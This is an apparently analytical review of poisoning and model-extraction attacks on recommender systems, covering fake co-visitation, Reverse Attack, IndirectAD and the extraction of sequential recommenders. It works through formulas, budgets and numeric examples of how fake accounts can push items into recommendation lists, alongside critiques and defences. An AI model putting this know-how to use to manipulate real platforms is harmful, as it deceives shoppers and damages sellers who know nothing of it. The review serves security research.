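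Xie and colleagues' results are also mixed. On Gowalla, RevAdv gained more on LightGCN than on its own surrogate, which fits the co-occurrence account, while their runs with a LightGCN surrogate fit the structural one. CoVis, one of their baselines, tests planted links more directly. It was designed for recommenders based on association rules, uses no WRMF surrogate, and picks the items to pair with the target by solving a linear program. It raised HR@20 on all five victims in all three datasets, by 14% to 32% on the three graph models on Gowalla and by 8% or less in the other cases. Many of the smaller gains are within the variation between runs.

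The two accounts are compatible if the first explains why a planted link affects most collaborative filters and the second explains why the size of the effect varies. IndirectAD's results are too small and noisy to show how much of the effect remains when the model changes.

Mao and colleagues tested IndirectAD on three victim models, none of them a graph model. In a graph model, a customer who owns the headband is three steps from the hat, through the headband and then a fake user linked to both items. LightGCN should be able to use a path this short.

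### Detecting the pair

Mao and colleagues tested their fake accounts against one published detector, which starts with suspicious behaviour and spreads the suspicion through the network of users and items. Its AUC, the probability that it rates a random fake account as more suspicious than a random real one, was at most 0.22, and they conclude that IndirectAD is difficult to detect. However, random guessing would score 0.5, so an AUC of 0.22 means that the detector usually rated the fake accounts as less suspicious than real users. The fake accounts were therefore distinguishable from real ones, and a defender who knew to reverse the detector's ranking would score 0.78.

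The pairing is probably easier to spot. In a revised version of the paper, Mao and colleagues suggest watching for sudden changes in how often two items occur together, especially when one is unpopular. On a platform with a million users, a hat with 100 buyers and a headband with 10,000 would share about one buyer if purchases were independent. A 0.05% attack would add 500 accounts that own both. An attacker could put the pair in only some of the profiles, but that would weaken the link between the items. In the revision, they also limit their claim to the conditions of the experiments and leave tests against a real platform's fraud detection to future work.

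## Fake co-visitation (2017) and Reverse Attack (2021): working from the recommendations a site displays

An attacker using IndirectAD needs half of a platform's interaction data to choose a trigger item. The attackers in two older studies also plant links between pairs of items, but they hold no interaction data. They infer which items a site already treats as related from the recommendations it shows its visitors. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, tried this on five live services. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse Attack*, collected recommendation lists from live sites but attacked only recommenders that they ran themselves.

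### "People who viewed this also viewed"

Many shops and video sites show, beside each item, a list of others that the same people looked at. The list depends mainly on the item, so changing it changes what every visitor to that page sees. A co-visitation recommender, as Yang and colleagues call the system behind such lists, counts the visits to each item, w(i), and the times that someone visited two items together, w(i,j), for example by watching one video after the other. In the version that YouTube's engineers published, the similarity of two items is

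s(i,j) = w(i,j) / (w(i) · w(j))

and the page for item i shows the items most similar to it. Amazon's published version uses cosine similarity, as ItemCF often does.

The attacker picks an *anchor*, an item whose recommendation list they want the target to appear in, and repeatedly visits the two together. Suppose the last item in the anchor's list has 500 views, 20 of them shared with the anchor, while the target has 100 views and shares none. Both similarities are divided by the anchor's view count, so that count doesn't affect which item ranks higher. The last item shares 4% of its views with the anchor, so the target overtakes it once more than 4% of the target's views are shared. Five fake co-visits are enough, since they give the target 5 shared views out of 105, or 4.8%.

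The formula favours obscure items, because a small total makes each shared view count for more. YouTube limited this effect by leaving out videos below a minimum number of views. If that minimum were 500, the target in the example would need 400 more views to qualify. In the SharpAP and IndirectAD experiments, which used models with learned vectors instead, obscure targets gained the fewest viewers.

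### What lists and view counts reveal

Yang and colleagues define three attackers. The high-knowledge attacker has all the counts and the minimum, as an insider might. The medium-knowledge attacker sees the recommendation lists and each item's total views, which YouTube displayed. The low-knowledge attacker sees only the lists, as on eBay and Amazon.

The medium-knowledge attacker does not know the shared counts but can use the lists to find an upper limit on them. Suppose the anchor has 1,000 views and the top video in its list has 20,000. They cannot share more than 1,000 views, so their similarity is at most 1,000 / (1,000 × 20,000), or 1 in 20,000. Every video lower in the list is at most that similar to the anchor. The target therefore needs no more than 5% of its views in common with the anchor, which takes six fake co-visits instead of the five actually needed. The published formula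 uses the larger of the two view counts, but this argument requires the smaller. This is presumably a mistake, because the larger count would give a limit too high to be useful with YouTube's similarity formula.

An attacker who sees only the lists can tell which items are related but must guess their view counts. Yang and colleagues predict the counts from public features such as the number of reviews, then correct the predictions by trying the attack and watching the lists. If the target enters the list earlier than expected, the anchor was less popular than predicted, and if it fails to enter, the anchor was more popular.

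### Choosing the anchors

With a limited number m of fake co-visits, the attacker has to decide which lists are worth entering:

choose a set of anchors to maximise Σ p(j), subject to Σ m(j) ≤ m

Here p(j) is anchor j's share of all visits to the site, estimated from past views, and m(j) is the number of fake co-visits needed to enter its list. This is a knapsack problem, like choosing the most valuable goods that fit within a weight limit. Yang and colleagues solve it as a linear programme, which allows fractions of an anchor. This makes little difference, because the best solution needs to split at most one anchor.

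A bigger simplification is that they compute m(j) as though j were the only anchor. Each fake co-visit also adds a view to the target, which lowers its similarity to every other anchor. In the example, five co-visits with each of 100 similar anchors would leave the target with 600 views, under 1% of them shared with any one anchor. No number of fake co-visits would get the target into all 100 anchors' recommendation lists if, as the paper assumes, an item's co-visits never outnumber its visits. The target could enter at most 24 of them, using more than 100 co-visits for each.

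Yang and colleagues first tested the attack on an artificial site with 100,000 items. An attacker with low knowledge gained the target almost a third as much exposure as one with high knowledge. Rounding the displayed view counts to steps of 2,000 on items with 100 to 20,000 views reduced the medium-knowledge attacker's gain by about 40%, to roughly what the low-knowledge attacker gained.

The simulation therefore measures the value of knowing view counts but not the value of seeing recommendation lists. Its two simple baselines, which choose anchors at random or by popularity, also watch each anchor's list and stop when the target appears. Both did worse than the optimized attack at every level of knowledge, so planning helps an attacker who can already see the lists. The paper does not simulate an attacker who cannot see the lists and so would not know when to stop.

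### Three weeks on five live services

The live tests covered YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. On each site, Yang and colleagues randomly chose 20 items to promote and 20 to demote, spent about a week estimating the missing counts, and then attacked for three weeks from a single computer. They chose anchors related to the target because visits to two unrelated items might look suspicious.

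| Site | Popularity information | Outcome for promoted items |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | exact view counts | on average, each target entered the lists of more than 200 videos |
| eBay | purchases and reviews, no view counts | fewer anchors chosen than on YouTube, and a smaller share of attempts succeeded |
| Amazon | no view counts | some targets entered lists, but other lists disappeared during the test |
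| Yelp | reviews and local rank | on average, each target entered the lists of more than 20 restaurants |
| LinkedIn | none | each target gained about 15 appearances in lists |

The strongest result was on YouTube, where more than half of the attempts on chosen anchors succeeded at about 2,400 fake co-visits every 12 hours, or some 100,000 over three weeks. The anchors that each target captured had more than 600,000 past views between them, but Yang and colleagues did not measure how many of the anchors' visitors noticed the target or clicked on it. They avoided very popular videos, which would have needed more fake visits than they could produce.

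The 2017 study included a smaller test on YouTube's personal recommendations, which the site based partly on the videos a user had watched. The researchers registered 25 accounts as victims and chose anchors from the videos that these accounts had liked or subscribed to. YouTube recommended the target video to more of the accounts as the number of fake co-visits rose.

The attack did not always work. eBay gave much more weight to visits by registered users than to anonymous ones. Amazon showed the view-based list only for products with few recent purchases, and replaced it with a purchase-based list once sales picked up. Yang and colleagues excluded products whose lists disappeared, so the Amazon figures cover only lists that remained. They did not attack purchase-based lists because buying the products would have cost too much. On Yelp, the attack never displaced some of the listed restaurants,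 perhaps because they had paid for their places.

None of these tests had a control group of untouched items. Lists change on their own, and a demotion counted as a success if the target had left the list by the end, so some demotions might have happened without the attack. The promotions are more convincing, at least on YouTube, since a randomly chosen video is unlikely to appear in 200 new lists in three weeks without one.

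Yang and colleagues take eBay's weaker results as evidence that hiding view counts protects a site. But eBay also had shorter lists and a different policy on anonymous visitors, so the rounding experiment is better evidence for that claim.

The lists took 24 to 48 hours to reflect fake visits. Chen and colleagues set this delay to zero in their black-box attack. The delay might be longer on a site that retrains a large model than on one that updates counts.

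The researchers kept the attacks small and reported them to the companies. Still, on each site they tried to push half of the target items out of recommendation lists. They chose these items at random, so some probably belonged to sellers and restaurants that didn't know about the test.

The results apply to the sites as they were by early 2017. By then, YouTube's engineers had published a deep-learning system for personal recommendations, and Yang and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether their attack would work on it.

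### Later evidence from live services

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019) also attacked live services in *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*. They considered an attacker who tampers with unencrypted web pages, for instance on a public Wi-Fi network, so that other people's browsers open chosen videos or products without the users' knowledge. Because these visits come from real users, they are harder to distinguish from ordinary traffic. To avoid affecting strangers, the researchers ran the tampering attack only against their own accounts and tested fake co-visits with automated visits. They describe manipulation of real services as "feasible and sometimes effective".

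They also studied how much a site's lists reveal about its recommender. Using public data from YouTube, Yelp, the Chinese shop Taobao and the 360 app store, they trained classifiers to predict whether one item would appear in another's list. The most useful clue on all four services was the number of recommendations the two items' lists had in common. The classifiers were mostly very accurate, but the task was easy because the negative examples were random pairs of items.

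There appears to be no later published test of fake users or fake visits on a live recommender, but there is indirect evidence that sellers use the method. *Large-scale Fake Click Detection for E-commerce Recommendation Systems* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack called "Ride Item's Coattails", in which fake clicks link low-quality products to popular ones. The paper reports that its detector found such clicks quickly in real e-commerce data.

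### Reverse Attack: a map of items drawn from sampled lists

The co-visitation attack requires the attacker to know roughly how the site computes similarity. In "Reverse Attack", Zhang, Yuan and colleagues assume only that the site uses some kind of collaborative filtering. Their attacker trains a surrogate model on recommendation lists collected from the site.

The attacker collects recommendation lists in one of two ways. On a site that shows related items, the attacker starts at a random item, records its list, moves to one of the listed items, favouring those near the top, and repeats. On a site that makes personal recommendations, such as MovieLens, the attacker registers accounts, rates random items and records the recommendations each account receives.

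The surrogate has no users. It gives every item a vector of 128 numbers and learns to place items that the site recommends together close to each other, much like a map. (Yue and colleagues, in their 2021 attack, instead copy a sequential model by querying it repeatedly.) For an item i, an item j from its list and a randomly drawn item k that is not in the list, the loss is

−log σ(cos(i,j) − cos(i,k)) + v · max(0, b + d(i,j)² − d(i,k)²)

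where cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors, d is the distance between them, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Both terms shrink as j moves closer to i than k is. The margin b is larger for items near the top of the list, so the surrogate places them closest. The weight v is larger when the surrogate still ranks j far down. When an account has rated i, the rating multiplies the whole loss after subtracting the midpoint of the scale. On a scale from 0.5 to 5 stars, five stars gives +2.25 and pulls the items together, while half a star gives −2.25 and pushes them apart.

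The loss has two terms because victims measure closeness differently. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues compared item similarities in the surrogate with those in five recommenders trained on MovieLens-1M. With lists sampled from item pages and only the distance term, the correlation was 0.51 for CML, which uses distances, and 0.19 for BPR, which uses inner products. With only the cosine term, it was 0.25 for CML and 0.55 for BPR. With both terms, it was 0.65 and 0.56. The surrogate's form therefore affects how closely it matches the victim, and an attacker who doesn't know the victim's model can partly hedge by combining both terms.

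Zhang, Yuan and colleagues also trained surrogates on lists from live sites. Agreement@10 was 97% for Airbnb listings in Manhattan, 81% for Airbnb listings across the United States, 80% for Amazon books and 74% for Amazon as a whole, where they had sampled a tiny fraction of the catalogue. These figures are high for an attacker who knows nothing about the algorithm, but the surrogate may largely have been reproducing lists it had already seen, because the researchers drew the test items from the collected data and mention no lists held back from training.

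### From the map to fake users

To promote the targets, the attacker moves their vectors closer to those of other items, with a term in the objective meant to keep the changes small. The attacker then has to find clicks that would make the victim's own model change in the same way.

The solution is to simulate many random walks on both the original map and the altered one, stepping from each item to one of its close neighbours, and to count how often each pair of items occurs together. If a target and some novel occur together 40 times on the original map and 240 times on the altered one, the attacker should plant about 200 links between them. The count weights pairs of direct neighbours and pairs linked through a third item equally. Each fake user has 50 clicks, ten such pairs plus 30 popular items as filler, so those 200 links would use all the pairs of 20 fake users.

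Both attacks therefore plant fake co-occurrences, which Mao and colleagues later used to explain why attacks transfer. Unlike the 2017 attack, Reverse Attack uses the victim's recommendation lists to learn which links to plant, without a similarity formula.

### Results on nine algorithms

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues ran the attacks only on public datasets, for ethical reasons. Their HR@10 cannot be compared with the hit ratios in other papers, because their formula gives the share of all top-ten recommendations that are targets, so a score of 40% means that four in ten recommendations are targets.

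Four of the nine victim models are new here. ALS is the same kind of matrix factorization as WRMF, DCF combines factorization with an autoencoder, FAST is a simple factor model from the fast.ai library, and KGCN is a graph network that uses facts about the items. The table gives percentages for Amazon data, using music data for ALS, SVD, BPR and KGCN and book data for the other five.

| Victim | Agreement@10 of the surrogate | HR@10, random fillers, 1% fake users | HR@10, Reverse Attack, 1% | HR@10, random fillers, 5% | HR@10, Reverse Attack, 5% |
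|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ItemCF | 92.8 | 2.1 | 12.1 | 3.5 | 39.8 |
| ALS | 86.9 | 0.9 | 4.3 | 8.7 | 35.9 |
| SVD | 85.1 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 8.6 | 43.3 |
| BPR | 88.4 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 8.7 | 44.6 |
| NCF | 85.5 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 11.4 | 43.0 |
| CML | 89.5 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 10.1 | 51.0 |
| DCF | 75.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 45.1 |
| FAST | 82.2 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 11.3 | 36.6 |
| KGCN | 79.2 | 2.4 | 16.3 | 8.1 | 38.4 |

With 5% fake users, the attack had a large effect on every victim. With 1%, it was much weaker on all but ItemCF and KGCN. On MovieLens-1M with 1%, it scored 0.95% against CML and 0.97% against DCF, compared with 0.83% and 1.01% for random fillers. The attack clearly beats its rivals on the neural models only with the larger budgets, although the paper's text claims this without that limit. The 3.3% for random fillers on CML in the table is doubtful because four figures in that column of the paper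 are identical to those for a different attack.

A surrogate that closely copied the victim did not guarantee a strong attack. The surrogate reproduced ItemCF's lists best and DCF's worst, yet with 5% fake users the targets took a larger share of the places in DCF's lists than in ItemCF's. The attack depends on how easily new clicks can change the victim's lists, as well as on how well the surrogate reproduces the current ones.

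The comparisons with other attacks are the closest the paper comes to measuring how much the lists help. The older *bandwagon* attack, which pairs the targets with popular items, needs no lists. Against ALS, SVD and BPR with 5% fake users, Reverse Attack scored about twice as high as bandwagon on both MovieLens-100K and Amazon music. Li and colleagues' two methods, which require the whole rating table and knowledge of the algorithm, did better still. Reverse Attack reached between 75% and 94% of the better method's score with 5% fake users, but only 46% to 85% with 1%. The introduction's claim to outperform white-box attacks therefore holds for the simple ones but not for Li and colleagues'. The paper does not compare Reverse Attack with RevAdv, which searches over items as well as ratings and would have been a harder test.

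The budget also leaves out any accounts used to read the lists. For each public dataset, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues trained the surrogate on 100,000 samples gathered with the method for personal recommendations, in which each sample comes from its own account. Their tests on other data suggest that up to 15,000 samples would have been enough, but that is still about 16 accounts for each of the 943 real users in MovieLens-100K, whereas a 5% attack uses 48 accounts in total. On sites that show related items on public pages, the attacker can read lists without any accounts.

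In some of these tests, 5% is unrealistic because the platform is so large. The Amazon book data has about 8 million users, so 5% is some 400,000 fake accounts. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues argue that a real attacker would concentrate on one subcategory, and report that about three quarters of Amazon's subcategories have fewer than 10,000 items. They tested this on blues recordings in the Amazon music data, with 3,205 items and 6,772 users. With NCF as the victim, 100 fake accounts gave the targets 43% of the places in the top-ten lists, and ten accounts gave them 6%. The 43% is surprisingly high, since 100 accounts plant only 1,000 pairs of items, and many of the affected lists must belong to items that no fake user touched.

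In a last test, they retrained an NCF victim on ten successive batches of newer book ratings and attacked it each time with 5% fake users. The targets kept between 40.5% and 44.2% of the places throughout. The test does not measure how quickly the effect would fade without repeated attacks.

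## Yue and colleagues (2021): copying a sequential recommender from its top-100 lists

Reverse Attack uses a site's recommendation lists to work out which items belong together. A sequential recommender reveals more, because its list depends on the click history an outsider submits. Yue and colleagues use these lists to train a surrogate that imitates the victim, then use it to design fake users.

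Yue and colleagues assume an attacker who has no training data and does not know which items are popular. The attacker can submit any click history and gets back the victim's top 100 items, in order but without scores. The attacker needs to know the catalogue, since the method starts by drawing items from it at random. In the main experiments, the attacker also knows what type of model the victim is. The victims are NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec, each trained on MovieLens-1M, on Steam data and on Amazon beauty products.

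### Click histories made from the victim's lists

To imitate the victim, the surrogate needs click histories, each paired with the list that the victim returned for it. The simplest way to make these histories is to pick items at random, but random histories lack the patterns of real ones, such as watching the first film of a trilogy before the second.

A model that can predict a user's next click can also produce plausible histories, much as a language model that predicts the next word can produce text. The extraction method relies on this:

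1. Pick a random item and submit it as a history of one click.
2. Draw an item from the 100 that the victim returns, and add it to the history.
3. Submit the longer history, and repeat until it has 200 items for MovieLens-1M or 50 for the other two datasets.
4. Keep every list that came back along the way.

Drawing items from the list gives more varied histories than always taking the top item. Favouring higher-ranked items made little difference compared with treating all 100 equally.

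### The ranking loss

A model that imitates another usually learns from the other model's probabilities, but here the attacker has only a ranking. Take one submitted history and the victim's list for it. Let s(i) be the surrogate's score for the item in place i of the list, let n(i) be its score for an item drawn at random from the catalogue, and let k be the length of the list, 100 in the experiments. Training minimises the sum, over all histories, of

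1/(k−1) · Σ max(0, s(i+1) − s(i) + λ₁) + 1/k · Σ max(0, n(i) − s(i) + λ₂)

where the first sum runs over the k − 1 pairs of neighbours in the list and the second over all k places. The first term is zero when every item scores at least λ₁ more than the item below it, so it teaches the surrogate the victim's order. The second is zero when every listed item beats its random partner by at least λ₂, so it teaches the surrogate which items belong in the list at all.

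Suppose the victim's list is A, B, C, the surrogate scores them 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5, and both margins are 0.5, as in the Beauty experiments. A scores only 0.2 above B, which is 0.3 short of the margin, so this pair adds 0.3 to the first sum. B scores 1.3 above C, so that pair adds nothing. Averaged over the two pairs, the first term is 0.15. If C's random partner scores 0.6 and the partners of A and B score far below them, the second sum is 0.6 and the second term, averaged over three items, is 0.2. Training then raises A relative to B, and C relative to its random partner.

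The loss weights every pair of neighbouring items equally, so swapping the 99th and 100th items counts as much as swapping the first two. An attacker cares more about the top of the list, which real users see. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, keep this loss and add a term that gives the top places more weight, which slightly improves agreement on MovieLens-1M.

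### How closely the surrogate matched the victim

The table gives agreement@10 after extraction with 5,000 histories, where the surrogate is the same type of model as the victim. The victim supplies the lists in both versions, which differ only in their histories.

| Model | MovieLens-1M, random | MovieLens-1M, self-generated | Steam, random | Steam, self-generated | Beauty, random | Beauty, self-generated |
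|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | 0.605 | 0.747 | 0.642 | 0.722 | 0.511 | 0.425 |
| SASRec | 0.516 | 0.662 | 0.556 | 0.702 | 0.213 | 0.357 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.488 | 0.593 | 0.490 | 0.667 | 0.043 | 0.291 |

The self-generated histories averaged 0.574 and the random ones 0.452.

Yue and colleagues probably measure agreement on rankings of the whole catalogue, which makes the higher figures impressive. They measure the accuracy of recommendations by ranking 101 items, and their description could be read to mean that they measure agreement on the same 101. But two unrelated orderings of 101 items would share about one of their top ten, an agreement of 0.10, so a trained surrogate would be unlikely to score as low as 0.043, the lowest figure in the table.

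A surrogate can recommend well without matching the victim. On Steam, the NARM surrogate trained on random histories ranked a user's actual next game in the top ten of 101 games for 84.9% of users, and the victim did so for 84.8%, but their top-ten lists shared only 64% of items. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a surrogate's value to an attacker, who needs to know how this particular victim responds.

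Agreement was lowest on Beauty, where the average product has about 6.5 interactions and 99.98% of the table is empty. To test whether sparsity was the cause, the researchers raised the minimum number of interactions per user and per product from 5 to 8. Agreement@10 rose from 0.651 to 0.791 for SASRec and from 0.561 to 0.717 for BERT4Rec. But removing rare products also shrinks the catalogue, so the same 5,000 histories cover more of it, and the test doesn't separate this effect from that of sparsity.

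The advantage of self-generated histories over random ones is less certain than it looks from the averages. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM4MEA*, reran both methods with 5,000 histories on Beauty, Steam and video-game reviews. Self-generated histories did better on Steam for all three models, while random histories did better on Beauty for all three, averaging 0.656 against 0.387. Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, random histories averaged 0.627 and self-generated ones 0.565.

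For BERT4Rec on Beauty, random histories scored 0.701 in the rerun and 0.043 in the original. The data, the type of model and the number of histories were the same, so the difference probably comes from training details. I would not rely much on either figure.

Random histories may do well on a sparse catalogue because they cover more of it. After its first item, a self-generated history can contain only items that the victim recommends. Zhao, Sun and colleagues found on Beauty that almost no new products appeared after about 50 steps, and *Sim4Rec* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that such histories favour popular items and repeat themselves. By contrast, 250,000 random draws from 54,542 products would include about 99% of them.

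### A surrogate of a different type

The attacker may not know what type of model the victim uses, so Yue and colleagues tried every pairing of surrogate and victim. NARM was the best surrogate, with an average agreement@10 of 0.597, compared with 0.548 for SASRec and 0.471 for BERT4Rec.

These averages appear to include the cases where the two types match. Without those cases, the average for mismatched pairs is about 0.52, slightly below the 0.574 for matched ones. NARM, a recurrent network, imitated the two transformers about as well (0.58) as the transformers imitated victims of their own type (0.55).

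Later experiments found a larger drop in agreement when the surrogate and victim were different types of model. When Wang, Su and colleagues reran the method with 1,000 histories and SASRec as the victim, a SASRec surrogate reached 0.502 on both MovieLens-1M and Steam, while a NARM surrogate reached 0.354 and 0.187. The smaller budget may have hurt NARM more, but Zhao, Sun and colleagues used 5,000 histories, generated in their own way, and agreement on Steam still fell from between 0.75 and 0.81 for matched pairs to about 0.5 for mismatched ones. On Beauty it fell from roughly 0.7 to between 0.14 and 0.33. Knowing the victim's model type probably helps more than the original averages suggest.

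### How many lists the attacker has to read

Yue and colleagues count each history as one unit of the query budget, so a budget of 5,000 means 5,000 histories. *distill.py*, the extraction program they released, also takes the budget as a number of sequences. But the method needs the victim's list after every click and trains the surrogate on each stage of a history as a separate example, so it uses more than 5,000 lists.

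Each list takes one query, so 5,000 histories need up to about a million queries on MovieLens-1M, where each history has 200 items, and up to 250,000 on Steam and Beauty, where each has 50.

MovieLens-1M contains about a million ratings, so the attacker would click about as often as all 6,040 real users together. The attacker's clicks would equal about 70% of the real interactions on Beauty and about 6% on Steam. Each list is also 100 items long, so collecting a million lists from a site that shows ten items at a time would take ten million page loads. Zhao, Sun and colleagues found that extraction works less well from shorter lists.

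The 2017 co-visitation attack on YouTube made about 9,600 page visits a day from one computer. At that pace, collecting a million lists would take more than three months. An attacker with more machines could go faster but would be easier to notice.

The number of accounts is another problem. If each history needs its own account, the attacker uses 5,000 accounts to read lists from the MovieLens victim and then 60 to poison it. The reading accounts' clicks would also stay in the platform's data. At the next retraining, half of the interactions would be the attacker's, and a new model would replace the one the attacker had copied. The attack makes more sense against a service that accepts a click history through a public interface, or one that recommends to anonymous visitors without learning from them.

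Zhao, Zheng and colleagues consider intensive querying at scale impractical, so their DDSP attack avoids it. Using fewer queries helps. In the original tests, agreement rose quickly with the first histories and then levelled off, and the rerun by Wang, Su and colleagues with 1,000 histories still reached an agreement of 0.689 for NARM on MovieLens-1M. But 1,000 histories can still require up to 200,000 lists, which is a lot of traffic for a service with 6,040 users.

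### From the surrogate to fake users

The fake histories alternate between a target and some other item, an idea that Yue and colleagues take from co-visitation attacks. The surrogate's job is to choose the other items:

1. Start the history with a target, then add a random item as a placeholder.
2. Run the history through the surrogate, and compute how a small change in each item's vector would affect the loss for predicting the target as the next click.
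3. Shift the placeholder's vector in the direction that makes the target more likely.
4. Find the ten items whose vectors are *least* similar to the result, and replace the placeholder with one of them at random.
5. Add a target, and repeat from the placeholder until the history is long enough.

The attack chooses items that point away from the target because the fake histories are training examples, and a model changes most when an example contradicts its predictions. If the model already predicts the target after a certain product, another history with that sequence changes it little, but a history in which the target follows an unlikely product produces a large correction. The aim is a retrained model that recommends the target even after seemingly irrelevant clicks.

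Yue and colleagues concede a weakness in the method, since a history in which every second click is a target looks suspicious. They suggest mixing in other items to hide the pattern.

To reduce retraining, they promote 25 targets at once, drawing one at random each time the history needs a target. They then retrain the victim with 1% fake users and average the results over the targets.

### What the fake users achieved

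The table gives NDCG@10 before and after poisoning, averaged over the three victim models. Popular targets come from the top 20% of items, unpopular ones from the bottom 20%. The last column is a weighted average in which the middle group has three times the weight of each of the others. For Beauty, that column shows the published averages, 0.066 before poisoning and 0.240 after, which this weighting closely approximates.

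| Data | Fake users | Popular | Middle | Unpopular | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 60 | 0.207 → 0.256 | 0.036 → 0.056 | 0.007 → 0.022 | 0.064 → 0.089 |
| Steam | 3,345 | 0.317 → 0.341 | 0.011 → 0.020 | 0.000 → 0.004 | 0.070 → 0.081 |
| Beauty | 402 | 0.256 → 0.422 | 0.027 → 0.220 | 0.004 → 0.119 | 0.066 → 0.240 |

The attack had a much larger effect on Beauty than on Steam or MovieLens-1M. On Steam, more than 3,000 fake accounts moved the average by about 0.01. The effect on MovieLens-1M was in between, and much of the gain came from one victim model, SASRec, where popular films rose from 0.217 to 0.351 while barely moving on NARM.

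Yue and colleagues conclude that poisoning helps less popular items more, because exposure rose by 30.8% for popular targets, over 300% for middle ones and over 1,000% for unpopular ones. But those percentages start from very different baselines. In absolute terms, popular targets gained the most, 0.080 on average across the three datasets, compared with 0.074 for middle ones and 0.044 for unpopular ones.

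All these scores come from the lenient test that ranks each item against 100 random ones, so they are hard to translate into what shoppers would see. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) reports that an item ranked 1,490th out of 10,000 has more than a 90% chance of reaching the top 20 when it is compared with only 100 random items.

The same effect is even larger on Beauty. Suppose a target ranked about 4,300th out of 54,542 products for every user. About 8% of products would rank above it, so about eight of the 100 random rivals would, and its NDCG@10 on this test would average 0.24. That equals the score after the attack, even though no user would have the target in their real top ten. Users surely differ, and some may well have seen the targets, but we can't tell how many from the published score.

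The test may even make the worse attack look better. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) warns that rankings against sampled items are not always consistent with full rankings and can lead to wrong comparisons between models. Comparisons between attacks could go wrong in the same way, since one attack might move a target from 10,000th place to 2,000th for all users while another moves it into the top ten of the full ranking for a few.

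The poisoning results also don't show what happens when the attacker guesses the wrong type of model, because the paper reports tests with different surrogate and victim types only for extraction. The missing experiment would have been easy to run, since *distill.py* lets the user choose the two types separately.

### Designing on the victim itself

To test how much an attacker would gain from a perfect copy, Yue and colleagues designed fake users directly on the victim, with full access to its weights. These did about as well as the fake users designed on the surrogate. The researchers infer that the method for generating profiles, rather than the surrogate's similarity to the victim, may be what limits poisoning. They present the comparison as a bar chart, so the size of any gap is uncertain.

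The profile pollution attack appended ten items to each history on MovieLens-1M and two on the other datasets. It searched for items much as the fake-user attack did, but it took the ten candidates most similar to the shifted vector, tried each on the surrogate and kept the one that gave the target the highest rank. With NARM, pollution designed on the surrogate had 94.8% of the effect of pollution designed on the victim on MovieLens-1M, 66.2% on Steam and 55.6% on Beauty.

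The loss was greatest on Beauty, where agreement was lowest, but agreement doesn't fully explain the size of the loss. NARM's agreement@10 was similar on MovieLens-1M (0.747) and Steam (0.722), yet the surrogate lost far more on Steam. One reason may be that pollution on MovieLens-1M was close to the maximum score. Popular films reached 0.987 out of 1 with NARM, so a design based on the victim had little room to do better.

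Pollution needs a more accurate surrogate than poisoning does. In pollution, the surrogate stands in for the exact model that will produce the recommendations, and the search picks the one item out of thousands that the surrogate responds to most strongly. An error in the surrogate leads directly to a worse choice. In poisoning, the surrogate only has to find items that don't go with the target. Most of a catalogue of 54,542 products fits that description, so even a mediocre surrogate will find some.

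Poisoning also changes the victim, because the platform retrains it on data that include the fake users. Real users get their lists from this retrained model, but the search computes its gradients on a model trained without the fake users and, unlike RevAdv, does not predict the effect of retraining. This limitation remains even if the attacker has the victim's exact weights, since those weights are from before the retraining.

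This helps explain why poisoning beat pollution on Beauty with NARM as the victim, although pollution was much the stronger attack on MovieLens-1M. The published figures for Beauty imply an average NDCG@10 of about 0.23 after poisoning and 0.19 after pollution. Pollution used only two items there and a surrogate that matched the victim poorly. The poor match weakened poisoning less, and a product with six or seven interactions is easy to influence with new data.

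The comparison shows that the surrogate's fidelity mattered little for poisoning with this way of building profiles. A simpler baseline in the same experiments alternates the targets with random items and needs no surrogate. The surrogate can add only the difference between that baseline and the full attack, so a better surrogate can improve only that part. A method that depended more on the surrogate might benefit more from an accurate one.

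Wang, Su and colleagues found evidence of this by running two other poisoning attacks with surrogates extracted by different methods, using SASRec as both surrogate and victim. One was LOKI, a 2020 attack on sequential recommenders that normally trains its surrogate on the victim's full data. The other used T-FGSM, the same kind of gradient step as in the attack above. In both attacks, surrogates that matched the victim better produced more effective fake users. For LOKI, the best extracted surrogate did about as well as the one trained on the real data.

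That result covers one type of model, and the paper shows it only as a chart, but it is still evidence against a general rule from the 2021 finding that attackers don't need a good copy. For a platform, making extraction harder would probably do little to prevent poisoning with the alternating profiles, because a rough surrogate, or none, already gives the attacker most of the effect. It could help against an attack like LOKI, provided the attacker has no other source of training data.

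## Extraction with little data or a language model (2024 to 2026), and defences against it

Most extraction research since 2021 has tried to make the surrogate a closer copy of the victim, as measured by agreement@10. Profile pollution is a more practical test because it shows whether items chosen on the copy also work on the victim. A closer copy may not help with poisoning, which takes effect only when the victim retrains. In 2021, Yue and colleagues saw little benefit from designing fake users on the victim itself rather than on a copy.

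### What a tenth of the data is worth

Yue and colleagues' method needs a victim that accepts any click history as input. *Model Stealing Attack against Recommender System* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) extends extraction to recommenders that only serve known users. The victims are BPR, NCF and logistic matrix factorization (LMF), which turns the inner product of a user vector and an item vector into a click probability.

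The experiments split each dataset into two halves with different users but the same items, and train the victim on one half. The attacker holds 10% of that half, plus the other half, which stands in for a competitor's data. The attacker can read the victim's top-50 list for each user in the 10%. On MovieLens-1M that would be about 300 lists, if the 10% is a sample of users. The surrogate learns from the real clicks, blends in item vectors learned from the competitor's data, and finally trains on the lists.

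The table gives agreement for each combination. Ta-feng is purchase data from a Chinese grocery store.

| Data | Victim | 10% of data only | With lists | With competitor's data | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | BPR | 0.499 | 0.511 | 0.628 | 0.651 |
| MovieLens-1M | NCF | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.440 | 0.441 |
| MovieLens-1M | LMF | 0.275 | 0.287 | 0.527 | 0.563 |
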